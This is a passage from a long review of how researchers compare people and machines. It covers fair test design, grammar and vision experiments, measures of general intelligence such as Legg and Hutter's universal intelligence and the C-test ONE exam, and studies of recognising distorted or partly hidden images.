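It can be hard to say which changes are small. With photographs, researchers often mean changes that people can't see. In a well-known example, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda led a network to label it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Buckner cites experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which suggest that such changes work by altering fine patterns that people overlook but that help to identify objects in ordinary photographs. A change we can't see may therefore alter something useful for identifying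 the object. The label "gibbon" is still wrong, but the error doesn't prove that the network had learned nothing real about pandas.

### Making the comparison fair

These problems call for better experiments, which Firestone models on research with infants. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but this may be because they have poor control of their hands. In puppet shows staged by psychologists, however, they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating object to fall. *Thinking Animals*, a review of a book on animal cognition, notes that presenting several species with the same task doesn't mean "giving the same test".

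Firestone describes three ways to make a comparison between people and machines "species-fair". One is to give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a picture can fool a network without fooling people, possibly because the human eye never picks them up. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several networks, then looked for changes that would still make the networks label a cat as a dog. The changes that worked added features that look dog-like to people too, and people who saw the picture only briefly also took it for a dog.

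Another way is to put people under the machine's limits. Some networks confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". They have to choose from a fixed list and can't answer "none of these", so the label is less absurd than it looks. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

A fair test sometimes needs different materials for people and machines. In 2016, Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred pictures step by step until most people could no longer recognise the object. Between the last recognisable version and the next step, the share of people who named the object fell by 71 percentage points on average. For machines shown the same images, the drop was only 14 points, and the researchers concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the machines lacked.

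But they had chosen the fragments by testing people. Funke and colleagues repeated the search with a network instead of human volunteers, to find the smallest fragments the network could recognise. The network's drop was 0.99. This isn't strictly comparable with the 0.71 for people, because 0.71 is a change in the share of people who succeeded and 0.99 is a change in one network's estimated probability of the correct label. Still, the result undermines the claim that only people depend on precise details, because the network also depends on precise details, though different ones.

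Firestone considers that difference relatively minor, like that between a child who prefers stickers and an adult who prefers money, though both learn from rewards. He may be right for a theory of vision, but which part of an object the machine needs to see matters a good deal to someone who has to work with it.

Fair tests can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for speech, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some words but never its grammar. Firestone's equivalent for machines was judging whether two shapes are the same. Junkyung Kim and colleagues had trained nine networks on such problems, and all did little or no better than guessing. Firestone took this to be a deep difference.

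Funke and colleagues then tried a larger network that had already been trained on ordinary photographs. It reached high accuracy on these problems after 28,000 training pictures, whereas Kim's group had used a million. Kim's group had suggested that feedback mechanisms, such as attention or working memory, were probably important for the task, but the larger network had no feedback connections. With only 1,000 training pictures, it too did worse on "same or different" problems than on problems about position. Funke and colleagues warn against concluding much from this, since people come to the test after a lifetime of looking at things.

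Their checklist for such studies has five points:

- Isolate the property you want to study. People and machines differ in so many ways that a gap in scores rarely has one obvious cause.
- Align the conditions, including instructions, timing and earlier experience, and state any differences that remain.
- Distinguish what is enough to solve a task from what is necessary. A mechanism that works may not be the only one, or the one people use.
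- Test whether a finding holds for other tasks and data.
- Resist human bias, both in choosing the materials and in interpreting the results.

Nobody can follow the second point perfectly, so critics can usually find grounds to call a comparison unfair. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* accepts Firestone's argument and concludes that it is unclear whether networks generally lack human-like effects in vision or only appear to because the tests are unfair. Researchers could limit the problem by saying in advance which obstacles they mean to remove and what result would persuade them that a difference is real.

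### Nested sentences, before and after

A study of grammar shows how much test conditions can matter. It used sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are...", where a reader has to connect "holds" with "man" and "are" with "keys" across the words between them. Linguists care about such sentences because many regard the ability to nest one clause inside another as a hallmark of human language.

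*Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reports that Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested whether the language model GPT-2-XL could choose between a singular and a plural verb in nested sentences. It was nearly perfect on short ones, but when three words were added, such as "near the cabinet", it was wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. GPT-3, which is much larger, also failed to beat chance on such sentences in a separate test. People had done better, and Lakretz's group concluded that models of this type are fundamentally limited.

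However, the people had received instructions, examples and feedback on their answers, while the models had received only the test sentences. Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with another model, Chinchilla, and put several example sentences before each test sentence. Chinchilla then did better than people even in the hardest conditions. According to Millière and Rathkopf, it also handled deeper nesting than the people had faced. In Lampinen's reanalysis of the human results, people seemed to do little better than guessing on the first few difficult sentences, even after their training.

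| | Model's help | Result on the hard sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | None | Below chance |
| GPT-3 | None | No better than chance |
| Chinchilla | Several examples | Better than trained people |

Both the model and the amount of help changed, so the comparison can't fully separate their effects. GPT-3's failure makes it less likely that size alone explains the improvement, but it doesn't rule that out. The examples probably revealed what Chinchilla already knew by showing it what kind of task it was doing, since a handful of sentences seems too little to teach nested grammar from scratch. Even if the examples did teach it the grammar, the people had been allowed to learn from examples too.

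These models are all old now, so the study is mainly useful as a lesson in method. It removes the evidence for a fundamental limit, but it doesn't show that Chinchilla was better at grammar than people, because nobody knows how many prompt examples are equivalent to a person's training session.

### Controls from research on animals and babies

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also wants AI researchers to learn from psychologists, but she worries more about machines that pass tests they shouldn't. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her 2025 keynote at the AI conference NeurIPS, she tells the story of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who answered questions by tapping a hoof. He could apparently do arithmetic, read a clock and name the composer of a piece of music. Sceptics suspected his trainer was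 signalling to him, but Hans could perform even when the trainer was away. An official inquiry in 1904 declared his abilities genuine.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran more careful tests. He found that Hans couldn't answer if the questioner didn't know the answer, or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Questioners were changing their expression slightly when the horse reached the right number of taps, and Hans had learned to stop at that moment. Pfungst couldn't suppress these signs even when he tried.

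Sending the trainer away was also a control, but it tested only for deliberate trickery by one person. Pfungst's controls separated two explanations that normally predict the same behaviour, by creating situations in which a horse that could calculate would succeed and a horse that read faces would fail. Hans had a remarkable social ability, but he couldn't do arithmetic, and saying so isn't chauvinism. His method failed when nobody present knew the answer, which is when arithmetic is most useful.

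Mitchell's other main example is a 17-year argument about whether infants prefer helpful characters. In 2007, researchers reported that they do. Babies watched a puppet show in which a circle tried to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Afterwards, most babies reached for the triangle. In 2012, a second group noticed that the circle had bounced when it reached the top. They varied which scenes included the bouncing, and babies tended to choose the character from the scene that had it. When the circle bounced in both scenes, babies chose each character about half the time. The first group's lead author replied in 2015 that the new puppet shows might have hidden the circle's goal. In 2024, a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

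Mitchell considers this kind of back-and-forth essential to science and says it is rare in AI, where conference reviewers tend to dismiss such work as "incremental". She gives six principles:

- Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in other creatures and machines. A monkey that appears to be smiling is terrified.
- Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design controls for other explanations.
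- Vary the test items.
- Investigate how the system produces its answers.
- Distinguish performance from competence.
- Study errors, and publish negative results.

Funke and colleagues' outline experiment meets several of these, and its patch-reading network closely resembles Hans. Mitchell's group has found that some AI models solve ARC-style puzzles using rules the puzzle designers never intended.

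### Underrating and overrating machines

These authors all accept that a test can mislead in either direction, but they disagree about which mistake is more common. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily take a language model's failure as proof that it lacks an ability, and seldom make the allowances for it that they would make for a person. They suspect this comes from a reasonable wish not to treat machines as human. Mitchell sees AI companies test their systems on narrow tasks and then make sweeping claims about reasoning or understanding. Neither side counts how often each mistake occurs. Both could be right, since they are mostly describing different people.

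The disagreement affects how each side reads the evidence. When GPT models did worse on letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, Mitchell and a colleague saw a lack of robust analogical reasoning, while defenders of the models blamed the counting that the new puzzles required. Both sides also cite work by Ilyas and colleagues on image networks. Buckner uses it to argue that the networks respond to real and useful patterns, while Voudouris and colleagues treat it as evidence of brittle, non-human-like recognition and compare the networks to Clever Hans. These readings are partly compatible, because a pattern can be useful in ordinary photographs but easy to disrupt in altered ones.

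Voudouris and colleagues want equal protection against overrating and underrating. They illustrate underrating with dogs. In an early test, an experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container out of sight, hid the reward and then showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, and researchers concluded that they couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the container had distracted them, and several other tasks now suggest that they can. Much as Pfungst had, the experimenters changed the suspected cause and checked whether the result changed with it, but their findings raised the estimate of the animals' ability instead of lowering it.

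When nobody has done that experiment, the consequences of each error can guide how cautious to be. A hospital that overrates a diagnostic system may harm patients. For someone checking whether a model can do something dangerous, underrating it is the bigger risk, because a better prompt could later reveal an ability the test missed.

Millière and Rathkopf consider a version, specific to language, of the previous section's argument that people are the only clear example to measure against. On this version, humans are the only indisputable case of thinking that uses language, and language models learn from human text, so human cognition seems the natural standard. They agree that research has to start there, but they would use human abilities as a guide to what to look for, without requiring a machine's abilities to match them. As researchers learn how the models work, they may replace the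 human categories with others that describe machines better.

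## The case for measuring generalisation without people

Some researchers would leave people out of the measurement. A human score is informative while machines do worse than people. Once several machines can solve everything people can, they all get full marks, and the test no longer shows which of them generalises best. The designers can write harder questions, but at some point nobody can write them or check the answers. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, argues that any test that takes its difficulty levels from people or current AI soon becomes circular or too easy.

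How hard people find a task can be a misleading guide to how hard it is for a machine. People find it easier to walk across a cluttered room than to play strong chess, but for machines the order is reversed. Computer scientists call this Moravec's paradox, and a common explanation is that evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed to survive. If so, a ranking of tasks by human difficulty reflects our evolution as well as the tasks.

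### The dispute over whether people are general

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner then at Meta, thinks human intelligence is a poor model of generality because it is itself specialised. He argued in a Paris talk in February 2025 that "artificial general intelligence" is a misnomer for this reason. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes the talk. On a podcast that December, he called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS". His example was chess, which he said people play badly because they don't have the memory to search through the possible moves.

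Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Hassabis accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he described brains as approximate Turing machines (idealised computers that can run any program). He argued that such a system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

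*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun et al., February 2026) argues that people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. On this view, we feel general because we can't see our blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, shows how far a person can adapt to chess, yet it isn't particularly hard to write a program that beats him. The paper concludes that he is good at chess only by human standards.

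The two sides mean different things by "general". Hassabis's sense is of little use for measurement because it allows unlimited time. Legg and Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that solving a problem in the very long run might take hardly any intelligence, since trying a vast number of solutions could be enough. The Carlsen argument also has a weakness, because it replaces a comparison with people by one with computers, which is no more "objective". But it does show that people can't reach some levels of skill, however much they practise.

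Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. They would judge it by how fast it learns new tasks. LeCun's side has a good argument against treating people as the model of generality, but both halves of this definition still refer to people, so it doesn't provide a measure without them.

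### Scoring an agent in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter proposed a measure that does not use people as the standard. They imagine an agent that repeatedly chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward from its environment. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or job can be written in this form.

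An agent's universal intelligence is its total reward across all such environments, with the simpler ones counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is one environment. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
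- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

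The weights have to be unequal because equal weights over infinitely many environments would not give a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 as its first four terms, but its fifth term is 58. We choose 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, and Legg and Hutter want the score to reward agents that make this kind of choice.

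Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It is superb at chess, but chess is only one environment, and it has little weight because it takes many bits to describe. A crude program that remembers which action led to reward after each observation would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. The measure treats people like any other agent, and Legg and Hutter don't know how well people would score. They describe much of the human brain as "quite specialised" for handling information from the senses, and suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

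Like Chollet's formula, the score depends on finding shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Some of the shorter candidates may run for ever, and no general method can tell which ones will stop. The length of any program that works is an upper limit on K, so approximations are possible. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to build a practical test by approximating the score.

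Goldfeder and colleagues reject universal intelligence as infeasible, since no finite system can do well in every computable environment. This is a fair objection to using universal intelligence as an engineering goal, but a weaker one to using it as a scale, because a scale can extend beyond anything we expect to measure. Legg and Hutter also say they were offering a definition, not a test. Mathematicians similarly define a random sequence as one without any pattern, although nobody can check for every pattern.

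The weights are harder to defend. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost every environment has a complexity above 100 bits, yet environments at or below 100 bits determine almost the whole score. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of plain text. Describing a kitchen or a hospital would surely take far more, so an agent's ability to cope there would hardly affect its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

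The choice of reference machine causes a deeper problem. Suppose environment A takes 10 bits to describe on one machine and 20 on another, while the reverse is true of environment B. An agent that masters only A will outscore an agent that masters only B by about a thousand to one on the first machine, and lose by the same margin on the second. Legg and Hutter knew that the agents' ranking could change but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple.

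*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how much a score can depend on the choice of reference machine. AIXI is a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. With a different machine, the same agent can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any program can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. One remedy would be to find a "natural" machine, for example by requiring that some standard machine can imitate it with a short program. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that someone then has to choose the standard machine. People's assumptions can therefore still influence the score, even though no person takes the test.

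### An exam with difficulty in bits

Hernández-Orallo's test, C-test ONE, turns these ideas into an exam that current models can sit. The solver sees the start of a sequence and has to continue it. The difficulty comes from a relative of Kolmogorov complexity that the mathematician Leonid Levin introduced:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of [ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p)] among programs p that output x

Here ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits, and τ(p) is the number of steps it takes to run. A 10-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has a total of 10 + 10 = 20 bits. A 13-bit program that produces the same output in 8 steps has a total of 13 + 3 = 16 bits, so the longer program has the lower total.

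Counting time makes Kt computable. Once you have a program whose length plus log₂ running time is 16 bits, no program that runs for more than 2¹⁶ steps can have a lower total, so you can stop any program at that point without knowing whether it would ever finish. Kt is also a natural measure of difficulty. Levin described a search that tries all programs and gives the shorter ones more time. It finds program p within about 2^ℓ(p) × τ(p) steps. The logarithm of that number is ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p), so each extra bit of difficulty doubles the number of steps.

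The first C-test, from 1998, used letter sequences and a very simple artificial computer. It required every item to be *unquestionable*, meaning that no rule of similar length leads to a different answer. The sequence a, b, b, c, c fails this requirement. One rule is to write the first letter once, the second twice, the third three times and so on, which makes the next letter c. Another is to write a once and every later letter twice, which makes it d. The rules are about equally short, so a solver could defend either answer unless the item also gave the sixth letter.

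C-test ONE keeps this requirement but uses a language model as the reference machine. Its programs are phrases in ordinary English. A phrase is longer when the model gives its words lower probabilities. A word with a probability of one half adds one bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 adds ten. The running time is the number of tokens the model produces before it finishes its answer.

To make an item, the AI model Gemini 3.6 Flash invents a rule and writes out the sequence, and the program runs the rule repeatedly to check that it always gives the same terms. The model then looks for rival rules that fit the opening but continue differently. If a rival is too simple, the program shows more of the sequence and tries again. A rival counts only if it is no more complex than the best rule plus a margin, which is the complexity that adding an exception would contribute. Without this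 limit, "the same rule, except for the next term" would disqualify every item. A small open model, Qwen3-14B, acts as the reference machine. It receives the visible terms with various hints, and the smallest hint that works sets the difficulty.

One sequence alternates between Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. The solver sees 13 terms, including four tastes: sweet, sour, salty and bitter. Without a hint, Qwen3-14B repeated "sweet" as the next taste. The hint "basic tastes" didn't help, but with "5 basic tastes" it gave the intended answer, umami. That hint adds 31.6 bits to the item's difficulty, and the 1,184 tokens the model produced add log₂ 1,184 ≈ 10.2 bits, for a total of 41.8 bits.

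### How twelve models did

Of 151 candidate items, 51 passed every check with Qwen3-14B. Hernández-Orallo gave these 51 items to twelve models, from the small OLMo-2-7B to GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model had three attempts at every item and had to get the next five terms right. No people took the test. The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, where −1 would mean that success always fell as difficulty rose.

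| Difficulty in bits | Items | Success, all twelve models | Success, six strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

A model's ability, also measured in bits, is the difficulty at which it would succeed half the time. For Gemini 3.8 Flash this was 143 bits. The abilities agreed well with an existing index that combines many other tests. So a difficulty scale can predict, without any human results, which problems AI models will fail, which is the main thing supporters of this position need to show.

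The correlation is weaker support for Kt in particular. Counting the characters in a rule's description gave a correlation of about −0.7, and leaving running time out of Kt changed the correlation only from −0.79 to −0.78. Running time could have little effect, since even a million tokens would add only 20 bits. With two other small reference machines, which certified fewer items, the correlations were −0.53 and −0.72.

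Hernández-Orallo's larger aim is to certify problems before any AI can solve them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve models, he estimates that success falls below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest item is at 380. He calls the range between them a "supra-intelligence window". It contains ten items, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them on most attempts. None of the twelve models ever solved another five. Those five items are better evidence than the window's width that some problems are beyond the tested models, though GPT-6 Astra was not tested.

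The procedure also overestimated some of the high difficulties, because it tries only a limited number of hints and can miss one that would give a lower difficulty. Two of the ten items rated hardest had descriptions that spelled out familiar lists, such as chess pieces and the colours of the rainbow, and the six strongest models solved both on most attempts.

Items that nobody has solved pose a more basic difficulty. When an untrained person solves an ARC puzzle, we know that someone found the rule from the demonstrations. Qwen3-14B certifies a sequence after receiving a hint, which for the hardest items is a full description of the rule. This proves that the answer follows from the rule, but not that a solver could realistically find the rule. Levin's search would eventually find it, but at 190 bits that could take about 10⁵⁷ steps. The check for rival rules helps exclude ambiguous sequences,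 but it can't exclude a rival that nobody thought of.

A short rule can also be very hard to discover. Encryption can turn a short instruction into output that looks random, so the solver can infer almost nothing from the visible terms. Such a sequence would still count as easy under Kt. This exam contained none because its reference machine couldn't carry out the encryption, but an exam that used a more capable reference machine might include them.

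### Human knowledge in the reference machine

Hernández-Orallo chose a language model partly because difficulty measured on an arbitrary artificial computer is itself arbitrary. A model trained on human text gives a more meaningful measure of simplicity, but that measure reflects human ideas of what is simple. In the taste sequence, a solver who answers "sweet" has assumed that there are four basic tastes, which fits everything shown. One of the rival rules rested on the same assumption. That rule didn't disqualify the item, because Qwen3-14B scored it as more complex than the rule with umami. A model trained on another culture's writing might have ranked the rules differently.

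Hernández-Orallo acknowledges the bias towards English and Western culture, and says other languages and reference machines could replace the current ones. His three reference machines ranked the twelve models in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. But all three are language models trained on human writing, so their agreement doesn't show what a less human reference machine would do. When he compared two of them on 28 shared items, each machine's own difficulty scale predicted its successes better than the other's scale did.

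C-test ONE therefore still relies on human knowledge, though it doesn't use human scores. This is close to Chollet's case for using human tasks, except that it uses bits instead of a human baseline. The test can replace people as a measuring scale, at least for problems of this kind. It can't show whether people would find the same sequences hard, because nobody has asked them.

The test also covers only a small part of generalisation. Its items are text sequences with a fixed rule, and the solver can't experiment or get feedback. A good score is no evidence that a model can recognise a dog behind a heap of stars, or give up a rule that has stopped working. Hernández-Orallo suggests small interactive games as a next step, using Kt to measure the complexity of a game's solution.

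## Do people cope better than machines with distorted and incomplete input?

People recognise things through fog, rain and dirty windows. If machines can't, that is a good reason to make them more like people. In 2018 machines mostly couldn't, but the best models now match people on most of the kinds of damaged image that researchers have tested, and do far better than people on some. People are still clearly better with pictures in which one thing is hidden inside another.

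### Noise, blur and bigger training sets

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* compared people with three networks trained on undistorted photographs. Most of its twelve tests had five or six participants, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then picked one of 16 categories. People and networks did about equally well on pictures in greyscale or false colours. People did slightly better at low contrast and much better on pictures with blur, rotation or random noise. When the noise was strong, one network classified almost every picture as a bottle.

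The researchers then trained new networks on distorted pictures. A network trained on one kind of distortion easily beat people on that kind, but the skill rarely carried over to others. Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white, while uniform noise makes every pixel a little lighter or darker at random. The two look much alike to a person, yet a network trained on the first did no better than guessing on the second. Networks trained on eight kinds of distortion at once still got only 11% to 14% right on a kind of noise left out of their training. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise got more than 70%.

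This was good evidence of a human advantage because it involved new kinds of damage to the input. The study's example is a carnival parade, where someone who has never seen a shower of confetti can still recognise what is behind it.

Three years later, in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures. The models had learned from between one million and about a billion images, and they were now more accurate than people on 12 of the sets. People stayed ahead on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures and pictures that give one object the surface texture of another. In all five, fine texture is missing or misleading, so the viewer has to rely on overall shape.

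Training set size made the biggest difference. Noisy Student, a conventional network trained on 300 million images, beat people by a wide margin overall. Training networks to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes made them worse at coping with ordinary distortion, and rotating a picture by 90 degrees halved their accuracy.

These gains may partly reflect training sets that already contained the distortions used in the test. Geirhos and colleagues thought that one of their best models, CLIP, had probably been trained on many greyscale and low-contrast pictures. If so, we can't tell from the narrowing gap whether models had become better at handling unfamiliar images.

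### Damage that models hadn't seen

Li and colleagues designed LAION-C to answer this question. To check that its distortions were less familiar to web-trained models than those in ImageNet-C, the usual older test, they used a standard measure of how much two sets of images differ in a network's internal representations. The distance from the LAION web collection was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. Models also do much worse on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence of novelty because familiar distortions can also be severe.

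The test has six distortions, each at five strengths:

- *Mosaic* rebuilds the picture from small photographs of roughly the right colour.
- *Glitched* shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels.
- *Vertical lines* redraws it with short, bent strokes.
- *Luminance checkerboard* makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.
- *Geometric shapes* scatters 150 to 1,000 shapes over it.
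- *Stickers* scatters 100 to 1,200 scraps of other photographs over it.

Nineteen students each did 600 trials, or 11,400 in total. They had practised on other distortions first, and they earned a bonus for high accuracy. Li and colleagues gave the same task to 58 vision models, and a sample of it to the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G had the highest overall score, and ResNet-50 is an older design.

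| Distortion | Average person | Best person | ResNet-50 | EVA-G | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 28.0 | 48.8 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 20.8 | 70.8 | 78.2 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 18.8 | 53.6 | 58.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 23.4 | 97.2 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 21.2 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 7.0 | 53.4 | 53.4 |

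Picking the best of dozens of models for each row gives the machines an advantage, so it is fairer to compare EVA-G with the average person. They scored within two points of each other on the first two distortions, and EVA-G led on the other four. Overall, EVA-G scored 67.5%, against 47.0% for the average person and 55.2% for the "best human observer". That last figure averages the best human scores on each distortion and probably combines several people, since each student seems to have seen only two of the six.

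The direction of each gap matters more than its exact size. Li and colleagues set the strengths so that either people or one particular model would be guessing at the hardest level, and different settings would have given different averages. People also beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. But different settings seem unlikely to reverse a lead of more than 40 points on the checkerboard.

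The results for shapes and stickers are the most surprising, because people did badly at filling in the hidden parts of an object, which is supposed to be a human speciality. The shapes hid 62% of the object at the weakest setting and 93% at the strongest, so often little of it was left visible. Li and colleagues suspect that some models used whatever background was still visible. For example, a patch of water between the stickers makes "boat" a better guess than "chair".

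Using the background is fair, since people could see it too, but it affects how the score should be interpreted. A model that infers a boat from the water may fail to recognise one on a trailer. The result shows that the best models get more information from a heavily covered picture than people do, but not that they are better at completing the hidden object.

Li and colleagues also suggest that some models had already learned to cope with covered pictures during training, when they had to fill in missing patches. This can't be the whole explanation, because BEiT-v2, which also learned by filling in patches, scored 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on geometric shapes.

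To check that the pictures could be solved, Li and colleagues trained one model on the distortions. Its score rose from 64.4% to 89.8% on geometric shapes and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. People's scores would have given far too low an estimate of how much information the pictures still contained.

The colour of an obstruction also matters, and it affects people and some networks differently. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, put horizontal stripes across 80 objects and showed them to 165 people for 150 milliseconds each. Accuracy was 93.0% without stripes, 87.4% with black stripes and 85.5% with stripes in the colours of the surrounding scene. Older convolutional networks did worst with black stripes. People judged whether two pictures showed the same kind of object, while the models chose from 1,000 labels,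 so only the order of difficulty can be compared, not the scores. A test that used only black stripes would make those networks look worse, relative to people, than one that used stripes in the scene's colours.

### A longer look

Both of the earlier studies showed people each picture for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise. Many image networks process a picture in a single pass, whereas people's brains can send signals back and revise a first interpretation. The short display was meant to leave little time for that. It suits a comparison between a network and a person's first glance, but it is a poor way to find out how well people can see. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might have done better with more time.

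Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, measured the effect of viewing time. They rendered 51 objects upright and at odd angles, and asked 24 people to choose between two names for each picture. With unlimited time, people chose correctly for 98.9% of the rotated objects, and the best of five vision networks for 70.1%. When the picture disappeared after 150 or 40 milliseconds, people's accuracy fell towards that of the networks.

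The researchers had picked about half of the rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet, got them wrong, which could have biased the test against networks in general. But people were still nearly perfect on the remaining rotated pictures, while the best network got 82%. The exception was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. It scored 97.7% on all the rotated pictures, so by 2024 at least one model had matched unhurried people on this task.

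These results weaken the 2021 finding that models led on 12 of 17 sets of pictures, because some of those leads might disappear if people could look for longer. They matter less for LAION-C, because Li and colleagues showed each picture for 2.5 seconds, which is longer than the two seconds Ollikka and colleagues' participants took on average when they had no limit. Finding a bird behind a thousand shapes may well take longer than naming an upside-down chair, but a few more seconds seem unlikely to make up a 47-point difference.

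### Objects in pieces

The strongest recent evidence that people cope better than machines comes from tests with broken outlines. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) reduced photographs of everyday objects, such as hats, lamps and bananas, to outlines and broke these into fragments. The fragments were either short lines that followed the object's edge or dots, which mark where the edge is but not its direction. The number of fragments ranged from 12% to 100% of the most that would fit without overlapping.

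Fifty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from 12 categories, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time. The researchers also tested 1,038 models. They tested the 621 that already had suitable labels without changing them. They also tested all 1,038 after using 120 other fragmented pictures to train a simple final layer that turned each model's internal activity into an answer.

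The study gives a curve for how accuracy rises with the number of fragments. For people it is 0.29 × ln(x) − 0.51, where x is the percentage of fragments shown. The curves imply these scores:

| Fragments shown | People | Adjusted models | Unadjusted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| 35% | 52% | 35% | 11% |
| 100% | 83% | 44% | 15% |

Without adjustment, most models therefore scored close to chance. After adjustment, they matched people when almost nothing was visible, but improved much less than people did when more fragments were shown. The short display time probably lowered people's scores, which makes their lead more impressive.

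Accuracy again rose with the size of a model's training set (the correlation was 0.81), and the design of the network mattered much less. Models trained on about five billion images began to approach human performance. The best of the adjusted models averaged 55% over all conditions, including the undamaged pictures, against 59% for the average person. GPT-4o needed no adjustment and was almost indistinguishable from people.

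People did better with lines than with dots, which suggests that they were joining up pieces that pointed the same way, a process psychologists call contour integration. Models showed the same preference, usually more weakly, and it was stronger in models trained on more data. Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that machines can learn contour integration from enough examples, without a design that copies the brain. They also found that models with a stronger preference for lines coped better with ordinary noise and blur.

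That last finding is only a correlation, and models trained on more data tend to be better at many things. The researchers therefore trained small networks on fragmented pictures. These networks became better at recognising fragmented objects and slightly worse at recognising ordinary colour photographs. They also relied on shape more than a network that other researchers had trained specifically to rely on it. But training with dots alone was enough to produce this effect, so it may not depend on linking lines that point the same way.

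Lonnqvist and colleagues suggest that models need so much data because photographers usually avoid obstructions, so training pictures rarely show the partly hidden things that people see all day. If they are right, a smaller collection of more cluttered pictures might work as well as billions of tidy ones.

### Fogged mirrors and hidden pictures

Two studies from November 2026 produced different results. In *Semantic Apertures*, Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026) imitated a shape wiped into a fogged mirror. The shape might be a guitar, but what shows through it is part of an unrelated scene. The viewer has to name the guitar and ignore the scene.

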